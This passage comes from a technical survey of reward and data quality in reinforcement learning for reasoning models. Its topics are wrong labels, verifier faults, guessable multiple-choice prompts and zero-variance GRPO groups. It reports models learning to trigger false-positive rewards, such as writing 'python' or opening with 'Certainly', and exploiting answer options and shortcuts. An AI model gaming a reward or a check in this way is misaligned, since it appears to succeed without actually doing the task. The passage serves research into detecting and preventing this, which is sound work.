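| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little from wrong or random rewards, or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained much less on the 2025 AIME, whose questions came out after the model was trained. True labels clearly did better there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

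Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels helped. Many were close to the right answer, so they rewarded largely sound reasoning, and a model can only match a label if it finishes its work and presents an answer properly. They suggest that random rewards helped because of clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, which can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit was reasoning in Python code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to over 90%. Responses with code were more often correct. When the team switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

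That explanation is contested. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's earlier exposure to test questions. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

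Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested a different kind of error. They used proximal policy optimization to train Qwen-2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For some questions, chosen at random, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. Training failed when 50% were reversed, the point at which J is zero.

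The model that Lv and colleagues trained started from about 5%, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test with a different prompt. Much of the rise may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Another experiment by Lv and colleagues is consistent with this. They rewarded the model only for using stock phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers, and its score still peaked at 70.21%. The score later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space.

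Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used, and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, list every valid answer to each problem, and used a rule-based checker and a second model to compare the labels with those lists. After reading 100 of the second model's verdicts, they added its mistakes to its instructions and ran it again. They found no errors in a fresh sample of 100 verdicts.

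This process removed the 16.4% of labels it judged correct, leaving 12,769 problems. If 16.4% was the true share of correct labels, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more of them only about 1% of the time, so the process may have missed some. In that case, some of the remaining labels would be correct, and the set would do less damage than one in which every label was wrong.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower after training on the cleaned set of wrong labels than after training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on the AIME and 8.5 on the American Mathematics Competitions. Training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding any boxed answer, which fits the idea that wrong labels mainly teach the model to present an answer. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

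The two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. On MATH-500, models trained on wrong labels scored 5.0 points below those trained on true labels in Shao and colleagues' study, and 9.0 points below in Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang also chose their own batch size, group size and learning rate, so the cleaning may not explain all of the difference between these gaps. The studies differ more in interpretation, because Zhu and Kang compared wrong labels with a reward for format alone and found that the wrong labels gave no additional benefit.

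Across the benchmarks, the drop in scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, including one designed to correct for errors, did no better than the standard algorithm. Rahman and colleagues found somewhat more tolerance, with Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph puzzles deteriorating when at least half the labels were corrupted.

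The SQL experiment is the best evidence on errors that people make in practice. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the 600 original examples or the corrected versions. They tested the models on a separate set in which 161 of 498 examples had also needed correction. The models trained on the original examples scored between 5.7% and 12.1% lower, a substantial loss but a modest one given that 62% of the training examples needed correction. Many of the wrong queries may have been inactive, meaning that no rollout ever matched their results.

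### Random, consistent and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are consistent once you account for the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they push the model in different directions on different questions and partly cancel out. Lv and colleagues' reversals were of this kind. A reversed question rewarded all wrong answers equally, so no particular mistake was strongly reinforced. The 150 steps they plotted, at 128 questions per step, also covered only about a third of their problems, so few questions, if any, were repeated.

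Consistently wrong labels lower the policy's final performance. For labels, Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already tended to give, and they trained it on each one three times. The model's average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it could produce the wrong answers more easily.

The most dangerous errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied these by building faults into a verifier for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the fault. When the verifier instead accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy ignored a trigger that worked only half the time. The effect depended on how much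 extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy used it at the start of training.

This explains why the overall error rate is a poor guide. Writing 128 earns a false reward on one puzzle, but writing "python" earned one on every task, so the policy learned the same trick from all the prompts. A verifier with this kind of fault may look accurate before training, when the policy rarely uses the trigger.

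This explanation does not account for every result. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero. J was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning by a factor of about 2.5. They attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning, but the formula for J has no term for that. With random rewards, J is zero and the model should learn nothing, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points.

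Random errors can also lower the final score by a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such errors lowered it by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed amount of training, a penalty for moving away from the original model and no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing those of up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in individual rollouts to be less harmful.

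Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which seems to be unusually tolerant of wrong reference answers. A developer using another model can measure its tolerance with a few hundred problems whose reference answers are trusted. The developer can replace a known share of those answers with the model's own common mistakes, then compare a short training run on the altered set with one on the original set.

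## Remove or rewrite questions that can be guessed

A prompt can have a flawless verifier and a correct reference answer and still reward a policy that has not solved it. Suppose the remainder puzzle came with four options: 8, 17, 23 and 38. The verifier only has to compare two letters, so it almost never makes a mistake. But a policy that picks a letter at random earns the reward a quarter of the time. A policy that tests only the last condition, the remainder after dividing by 7, earns it every time, because 23 is the only option that passes.

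*StructVRM* (2025), a paper on training models that work with images and text, scores multiple-choice questions by exact match and calls this feedback "noiseless". Exact match reliably shows whether the answer is correct, but not whether the reasoning is sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives each rollout one mark for whether the reasoning is accurate and complete and another for whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on the answer mark.

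### How much of the reward is luck

Suppose the policy truly solves a question with n options in a fraction q of its rollouts and picks an option at random in the rest. Its pass rate is then

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{n}$$

With q = 0.2 and four options, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so half of the rewards come from lucky guesses. The table repeats the calculation for other formats, and its last column is for a policy that can only guess.

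| Answer format | Pass rate if q = 0.2 | Share of rewards from luck | Chance that a pure guesser gets at least one of 8 rollouts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 60% | 67% | 99.6% |
| Four options | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Ten options | 28% | 29% | 57% |
| Open-ended, 1,000 equally likely answers | 20% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

If a policy cannot solve an open-ended problem, all eight rollouts usually score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. If the question is multiple choice with four options, at least one of the eight usually guesses correctly, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Such a question also looks moderately difficult, so it passes filters based on pass rate.

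Of ten rollouts for the four-option puzzle, two might work out the answer, 23, while two guess it and six guess wrong. The mean reward is then 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the four correct rollouts each get an advantage of +1.22 and the other six each get −0.82. A lucky guess is therefore reinforced as strongly as a sound solution. Guessing is still discouraged overall, because the advantages of the eight guessing rollouts add up to −2.45. In the previous section's error model, random guessing gives a false-positive rate of 1/4 and J = 0.75, which slows learning without reversing it. If the policy never solves the question, the updates from its guesses average out to zero and add only noise.

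Elimination does more damage. If the policy can rule out two of the three wrong options without solving the problem, its guesses succeed half the time and J falls to 0.5. If it can rule out all three, J is zero and solving the problem earns no more reward than eliminating options. Elimination also works on many questions, so a policy can learn it as a general method. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier medical study in which models learned to skip reasoning and output an answer directly.

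A question can have few possible answers even if it doesn't list them. True/false and yes/no questions have two. A question that asks for the remainder when a large number is divided by 7 has seven, so a policy that guesses at random gets at least one of eight rollouts right 71% of the time. Even when the range is wider, some answers may be much more common than others. If many counting problems in a collection have the answer 2, a policy that always writes 2 will be right more often than the range suggests.

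### Deleting guessable prompts

The simplest remedy is to delete these questions. *Kimi k1.5* excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For general question answering, it also had a model guess each answer eight times without writing out any reasoning, and dropped the prompt if any guess was correct.

A prompt passes this test with probability (1 − g)⁸, where g is the probability that a single guess is correct. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes 0.4% of the time, and one with four passes 10% of the time. With ten equally likely answers, 43% of prompts pass, although lucky guesses could still account for 29% of their rewards, as in the table. The test also removes about 8% of prompts that a model guesses correctly only 1% of the time.

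A model that answers correctly without written reasoning may have guessed, but it may also know the answer or be able to work it out without writing anything down. Removing such a prompt does little harm if the policy would also need no reasoning. But a much stronger model may answer directly where the policy needs several steps, so it makes sense to test prompts with the policy itself.

A developer who also knows the pass rate with reasoning can estimate how much of it is real. Rearranging the earlier formula, with g in place of 1/n, gives

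$$q = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

At a pass rate of 40%, the policy solves the prompt without guessing 20% of the time if g is 25%, but 37% of the time if g is 5%. The developer could keep the prompt with a g of 5%, which the eight-guess test would remove about a third of the time. The formula is only a rough correction because it assumes that rollouts with failed reasoning succeed as often as guesses without reasoning.

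Deleting guessable questions can remove a lot of good material. Albalak and colleagues found that 117,018 questions in their source collections, about 18% of the total, were multiple-choice. Another 5,375 were yes/no questions and 949 were true/false. Most of the multiple-choice questions came from Chinese school exams, but multiple-choice questions also made up 72.7% of one collection of American competition problems.

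These questions can also be hard to find. For multiple choice, the team removed phrases such as "rectangle ABCD", then searched the text for labels such as A, B, C and D in order. This search flagged about as many questions as the language model did. For yes/no questions, however, the text search flagged 5,357 and the model only 172.

### Rewriting them as open-ended questions

To recover some of these problems, Albalak and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, rewrite the multiple-choice questions in four steps:

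1. Extract the key information: the mathematical concept, the given quantities, a plan for removing the options and the form the answer should take.
2. Rewrite the question using this information.
3. Judge whether the new question is really open-ended, preserves the original information, makes sense without the options and specifies a clear answer format.
4. Verify that the output of the earlier steps is complete.

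One original question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and gave 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 as choices. The rewritten version asks for the same sum "as a single integer". The answer is still 77, but the policy can no longer get it right one time in five by picking a letter at random.

The process produced 88,983 rewrites that passed judgement and verification. The team then had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each one eight times and the 405B model three times. They dropped problems that neither model ever solved and those the 8B model always solved, which left 48,698. The filters used for the rest of the dataset reduced the set to 47,010, about 40% of the number of multiple-choice questions they had found.

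Most of the problems lost after judgement were removed by the solving test, which removes hard problems along with problems that have wrong answers. A team with a stronger solver could keep more of the hard ones.

Rewriting can also leave a question easy to guess. One original problem asked how two products compare, with the options "greater", "equal", "less" and "cannot be determined". The rewrite asked for one of the symbols >, < or =, which raised the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three. The judging step caught this example, but a rewriter that only removes the option letters will produce many more like it.

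Other questions make no sense without their options. "Which of the following numbers is prime?" has infinitely many answers once the list is gone. To prepare open-ended versions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of mostly ten-option questions in many subjects, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, removed questions that referred to the options or ended in an unfinished sentence. This left 7,130 of 12,032 questions. Their filter was crude and probably removed some questions they could have converted.

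Even a well-rewritten question may need a better verifier. For a multiple-choice medical question, the verifier only has to check a letter, but for the open-ended version it has to accept both "vitamin B1" and "thiamine". Rewriting can therefore stop rewarding lucky guesses but start rejecting correct answers, especially outside mathematics.

In *FEVO*, Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to write open-ended questions around individual options from multiple-choice finance exams, so one original could yield several new questions. They then checked that each question made a single clear request, had an answer that was easy to compare, was solvable and included the necessary context. The final set had about 32,000 questions. Questions built from the same original share facts and wording, so they add less variety than the same number of unrelated questions would.

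### The case for keeping the options

Guo and colleagues argue that deleting the options throws away useful information. An expert who writes a good distractor, or wrong option, chooses a mistake that people tend to make. If the policy makes the same mistake, it picks that option and gets no reward. They express the probability of a lucky reward as

$$P(\text{lucky reward}) = P(\text{flawed reasoning}) \times \left[(1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}\right]$$

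Here λ is the weight on random guessing, n is the number of options, and s is how strongly the policy favours the correct option, despite flawed reasoning, for reasons other than random guessing. Weak distractors make s large because the correct option is the only plausible one.

Suppose 80% of rollouts contain flawed reasoning, λ is 0.5, s is 0.9 and there are four options. The probability of a lucky reward is then 0.8 × (0.45 + 0.125) = 46%. Increasing the options to ten without changing s reduces it only to 40%. Keeping four options but improving the distractors until s is 0.3 reduces it to 22%.

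To test the effect of the number of options, the team took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and removed distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version and tested every trained model on all five. These are some of the results:

| Model and training format | Two-option test | Ten-option test | Average of all five tests |
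|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two options | 80.3% | 52.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten options | 77.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2-7B, two options | 77.6% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, ten options | 68.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

Models did best when the training and test formats were similar. For Qwen2-7B, training with ten options had no overall advantage over two, despite the much lower chance of guessing correctly. Part of the explanation seems to be a bias toward particular letters. After training on two options, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, although correct answers were spread evenly across all ten letters. Training on a mixture of formats did nearly as well as the best single format, so it is a reasonable choice if the test format is unknown.

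The quality of the distractors mattered more. For each question, the team sampled eight answers from a model and measured each distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. They then trained models on two-option questions with either the weakest, a random or the strongest distractor, and tested them on ten-option questions.

| Distractor kept in training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
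| Weakest | 39.87% | 49.36% |
| Random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest | 46.98% | 53.22% |

These results are better evidence that very weak distractors do harm than that the strongest ones help, because random distractors did almost as well as the strongest. The eight sampled answers could not cover all nine distractors, so the weakest distractor was always one the model had never chosen in the sample. With such distractors, the models soon solved many questions in every rollout and wrote shorter responses. Some of the harm may therefore come from groups of rollouts with no failures, which provide no training signal, rather than from rewarding lucky guesses.

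Guo and colleagues then developed a method for improving distractors. A language model writes new ones to replace any that the policy never chooses. Once every distractor attracts some wrong answers, the method repeatedly tries to replace the weakest with a stronger one. After seven rounds, it keeps the set with the most working distractors, breaking ties by choosing the lowest pass rate. This took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

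A distractor that a policy often chooses may also be a correct answer. In a check of 5,000 medical questions, the generator produced an option equivalent to the correct answer for 222 of them, including "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". The method uses a model to filter out options that mean the same thing as the correct answer. This filter could still miss an option that has a different meaning but also answers the question correctly, and the search for distractors that the policy often chooses would tend to keep it.

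The team trained both models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and averaged their scores over five medical tests:

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Best of three open-ended conversions | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Improved distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The main reported gains, about 3.2 points, are measured against the untrained models. Compared with training on the original options, the improved distractors added 1.7 points for Qwen2-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The team repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but the baseline scores nearly match those of the untrained models, so the repeats do little to confirm the smaller gains over the original options. In a separate experiment on law questions, the gain over the original options was 2.7 points, but the test had only about 100 questions.

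Four of the five medical tests were also multiple choice, which favours training with options. On the fifth, PubMedQA, training with the improved distractors did better than every open-ended conversion for Qwen2-7B but worse than every one for Llama-3.1-8B. It is therefore unclear whether the method teaches models medical reasoning or mainly to choose better among options.

### Harder options do not reliably stop shortcuts

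Raman and colleagues studied how models use options by testing 27 existing models on 15 benchmarks. They gave the models the questions with and without options, and sometimes the options without the question. To separate the use of options from plain guessing, they calculated

$$E = \left(A_{\text{options}} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{\text{open}}\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)$$

where A is accuracy in each format and k is the number of options. If a model solves 60% of open-ended questions and guesses on the rest, it should score 70% with four options. If it scores 90%, E is 0.2, meaning that 20 of every 100 questions need a better explanation than random guessing.

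Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning. Of the questions that reasoning models answered correctly with options and wrongly without them, only about 23% were explained by the model working out an approximate answer and picking the closest option. Models could also answer some questions from the options alone. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, without seeing the questions.

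To see whether harder options make questions less guessable, the team compared MMLU, which has four options per question, with MMLU-Pro, which has ten and was designed to be harder. They again showed the models only the options and adjusted for the different chances of guessing correctly. Most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options, but nearly all still beat chance. Reasoning models gained more from the harder options than other models gained from the easier ones.

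These findings conflict less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues changed the training questions and measured the scores of the resulting models, while Raman and colleagues trained no models and measured how much existing ones benefit from options. Better distractors can reduce lucky rewards without eliminating them. In an audit of model responses, Guo's team found that improving the distractors reduced lucky rewards from 26% of responses to 11%. The models they trained were also small and had no prior training as reasoning models, whereas Raman's team found that reasoning models exploited options most.

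Replacing 17 and 38 with 44 and 58 makes the remainder puzzle's options harder to eliminate, because each wrong number now meets two of the three conditions. But the policy can still find the answer, 23, by testing all four options. No choice of distractors can prevent this when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Options work better for questions such as a medical diagnosis, where the policy has to weigh the same evidence to reject a good distractor as to choose the right answer.

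According to a summary of the 2026 conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made. If so, withholding a reward for that option may not correct the misconception the option's author had in mind.

### Turning open-ended tasks into choices

Some tasks, such as writing a story, have no reference answer. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, made such tasks checkable by turning them into multiple-choice questions. They took about 20,000 requests from datasets in which one response was preferred to another. The policy sees each request with its two responses in random order, reasons about them and chooses A or B, earning the reward if it picks the preferred one.

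Training on these choices alone made the model's responses very short, so the team added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. On seven benchmarks of writing, conversation and instruction following, the combination beat reward-model training alone by an average of 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 2.30 for an 8-billion-parameter one and 0.50 for a model without reasoning training. In these comparisons, the choice questions also came from different data. When both methods used the same requests, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.75 points, which is a fairer estimate of the format's effect.

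With two options, a policy that cannot judge the responses still earns half the rewards by guessing, so these gains show that training can work even when many rewards are due to luck. The format is most useful when the alternative is an unreliable reward model. Adding two options to a mathematics problem with a short answer would only make the reward worse. The stored choice is also only someone's preference.

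### Open-ended answers can also come from shortcuts

Removing the answer options does not guarantee sound reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, numerical search or incomplete enumeration instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. They found these in 2.2% of cases on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. Short, easily checked answers suit a verifier best, but problems with such answers were especially prone to these shortcuts.

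The percentages are rough because it is hard to tell a shortcut from an acceptable solution. The team's detector agreed with experts on 75.4% of 300 solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified, and, based on the published totals, the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged.

One of the team's examples is debatable. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to find their approximate size, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched. The team counts this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right, and many mathematicians would accept the solution.

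The open-ended remainder puzzle has a similar weakness. A policy can try 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches 23. This proves that 23 is the smallest answer, but it does not teach the general method for combining remainders. A developer who wants to teach that method could replace the divisors 3, 5 and 7 with 101, 103 and 107. The answer could then be any of about 1.1 million numbers, far too many to try one by one in a rollout. The verifier would still only have to compare two whole numbers.

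## Why prompts that are always or never solved teach nothing

Larger divisors make the remainder puzzle hard to guess, but a weak policy may still fail it in every rollout, and a strong one may solve it every time. Either way, all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to compare. Researchers call such a group a zero-variance group.

### Identical rewards give zero advantages

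If every rollout gets the same reward c, the group's mean is also c and its standard deviation is zero. Training programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant, ε, to the standard deviation. The advantage of each rollout is then

$$A_i = \frac{c - c}{0 + \varepsilon} = 0$$

GRPO multiplies each token's update by its rollout's advantage, which is zero when a prompt is always or never solved, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Raising the learning rate does not help, because it only multiplies zero by a larger number. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the usual training curves do not reveal the problem, since loss and accuracy can look stable while much of the batch has no effect.

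Rollouts with the same score can differ greatly. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed rollouts from a model that could run code. Four reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth reached it after one failed attempt. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, then answered using a faulty algorithm. These mistakes need different remedies, but all eight rewards were 0, so GRPO treated the rollouts alike.

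*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that when all the rewards in a group are identical, the only part of the GRPO objective that remains is the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which does not depend on the rewards. He and colleagues leave this penalty out of their training, so such a group has no effect.

This assumes that the reward depends only on correctness. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) examines what happens when developers add a penalty for long responses. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but one gets a bonus of 0.001 for being short. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of about +2.65, as large as if it were the only correct one. A prompt that the policy never solves can then produce large updates unrelated to solving it.

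### How often a group has identical rewards

The pass rate does not have to be exactly 0 or 1 for this to happen. If the G rollouts are independent, they are all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a zero-variance group is therefore

$$z = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and a group of eight, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸ = 0.43.

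| Pass rate | Chance of identical rewards, G = 8 | Chance of identical rewards, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99% | 94% |

Groups with identical rewards are common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, trained a model on the MATH dataset with groups of eight, and 58.8% of 16,882 recorded steps had identical rewards. If every prompt had the same pass rate, that rate would have to be about 6% or 94% to produce this share. More likely, the dataset contained many prompts with pass rates close to 0% or 100% and fewer in between. The share also rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, as expected if the policy was learning to solve more prompts on every attempt.

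He and colleagues chose 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, yet 28% to 45% of groups still had zero variance. Across 245 training runs, the share of zero-variance groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. This correlation does not show how much harm those groups did, because the runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which both affect accuracy directly.

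### The expected signal at each pass rate

One way to measure how strongly a group pushes the policy is to square the advantages and add them up. Suppose m of the G rollouts are correct. In a method such as Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − m/G and each wrong one has −m/G, so the total is

$$m\left(1-\frac{m}{G}\right)^2 + (G-m)\left(\frac{m}{G}\right)^2 = \frac{m(G-m)}{G}$$

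The product m(G − m) is the number of ways to pair a correct rollout with a wrong one. Taking the order into account, a group has G(G − 1) pairs of different rollouts, and in each pair the first is correct and the second wrong with probability p(1 − p). The expected total is therefore

$$\frac{G(G-1)\,p(1-p)}{G} = (G-1)\,p(1-p)$$

This is highest at p = 0.5, where correct and wrong rollouts are equally common, and falls to zero at both ends.

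Standard GRPO divides every advantage by the standard deviation, which divides the squares by the variance, m(G − m)/G². The total then becomes G for every mixed group, however many rollouts are correct. In the first example of the remainder puzzle, two correct rollouts had advantages of +1.73 and six wrong ones had −0.58, and 2 × 1.73² + 6 × 0.58² is 8, apart from rounding. With one correct rollout or four, the total is also 8. Only the chance of getting a mixed group still matters, so the expected total is

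$$G\left(1 - p^G - (1-p)^G\right)$$

The table compares the two versions for groups of eight, as a share of the value at p = 0.5.

| Pass rate | Without dividing by the standard deviation | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 36% | 57% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% | 34% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% | 8% |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation flattens the curve, especially for large groups. At G = 64, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has almost the same expected total as one at 0.5. Within a mixed group, the rarer outcome gets advantages of larger magnitude, so a single failure among eight rollouts gets −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that as a policy approaches perfect accuracy, these large corrections become rare and may make training unstable.

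Zero-variance groups also dilute the updates from other groups. If half the groups in a batch each have identical rewards for all their rollouts, averaging over the whole batch makes the update half as large as averaging over only the groups with mixed rewards. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that discarding zero-variance groups after generating them changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. Discarding them also doesn't recover the computing time used to generate their rollouts.

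### A proposition about how much there is to learn

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general argument for prompts of intermediate difficulty. It considers training that maximises the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from the initial policy. By a known result, the best policy for this objective multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

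Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. But if the initial policy writes only wrong responses to a prompt, or only correct ones, every response gets the same factor and the rescaling cancels it. The initial policy is then already the best one for that prompt, so there is nothing to learn from training on it.

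For other pass rates, Bae and colleagues measure how far the initial policy is from the best one using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They state that this divergence, D, satisfies

$$D \geq \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of the reward, so the bound is highest at p = 0.5.

The proof assumes that the reward is 0 or 1, that p is the initial policy's pass rate, and that 1/β is much smaller than 1, which means a very strong penalty. It also drops the smaller terms of an approximation, and without them the inequality can fail. Their exact expression is

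$$D = \ln\left(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\right) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

With p = 0.5 and β = 1, this gives 0.120, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.125.

Penalties in real training are usually much weaker. With β = 0.001, the exact divergence is about 898 at a pass rate of 0.1, 499 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.9, and it peaks at a pass rate of 0.001. By this measure, the policy has the most to learn from prompts it very rarely solves, because a weak penalty allows the best policy to solve any solvable prompt almost every time.

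The proposition therefore gives good reason to exclude pass rates of exactly 0 and 1, where it needs no approximation, but not to prefer 0.5 under a typical penalty. Distance from the best policy also differs from how far one group of rollouts moves the policy towards it. The calculation of expected signal and the training experiments on difficulty filters, including several by Bae and colleagues, better support choosing intermediate pass rates. Even in those experiments, though, groups with no correct answers could have non-zero advantages, because the reward also included scores for format and language.

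### Training only on these prompts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the rule directly. The researchers sampled 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 190 MATH problems that the model solved every time or not at all. They trained the model on these problems with GRPO and tracked the advantages, the model's accuracy and its divergence from the starting model. The advantages vanished, and the penalty for diverging from the starting model dominated the updates.

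This matches the formula, but the study shows the results only as curves, without numbers. The average advantage is also weak evidence, because the advantages in any GRPO group add up to zero, even when the rewards are mixed. An average over tokens can differ from zero only because correct and wrong rollouts have different lengths. At the start of training, the penalty has no effect either, because the policy is identical to the reference model.

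Even 512 failed rollouts don't prove that a problem is impossible for the model. The true pass rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and at that rate, about one in 20 groups of eight rollouts would contain a success.

### Prompts with no signal now may have some later

A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 produces both successes and failures in only 8% of groups of eight rollouts, but in 47% of groups of 64. The larger group doesn't find more successes per rollout, however. Eight separate groups of eight have the same 47% chance of including at least one success, and the first success takes 100 rollouts on average either way. Spreading the attempts over training does have an advantage, because the policy may meanwhile learn something from other prompts that raises its pass rate on this one.

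Adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, can also help. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sets the temperature based on each prompt's history, which makes the rollouts more varied on prompts that have stopped producing mixed groups.

Developers can also rewrite a problem to make it easier. In the study with the 190-problem test, the researchers took problems that the model had failed eight times, replaced one number in each with an unknown, supplied the original answer and asked for the missing number. After training on these rewrites, the model averaged 36.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.9% after training on the original problems and 30.9% without training. Each problem could produce several rewrites, so some of the gain may have come from having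 more data.

Rewritten prompts must go through the earlier checks again, because a rewrite can allow more than one correct answer. Suppose the remainder puzzle is rewritten to give the answer, 23, and leave out the divisor 7, which the model must find. Then 21 is also correct, because 23 is also the smallest positive number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 21.

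Sometimes the policy never solves a prompt because the prompt is broken. One problem in the study asked how much a man spent in total on pills over 14 days. The model correctly answered $574, but more rollouts would not help because the reference answer was 41, the cost for one day.

### Getting an update from a zero-variance group

Other baselines can give non-zero advantages even when all the rewards are the same. Proximal policy optimization subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one. If the prediction is 0.3 and all eight rollouts fail, each gets an advantage of −0.3 before any further processing. *Shrinking The Variance* proposes a simpler baseline that combines the prompt's own average reward with the average across prompts. He et al. include made-up rewards when they calculate a group's mean and standard deviation. When 55% of the groups in a batch have identical rewards, their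 formula adds six small positive values to a group of eight failures, and each failure gets an advantage of −0.73.

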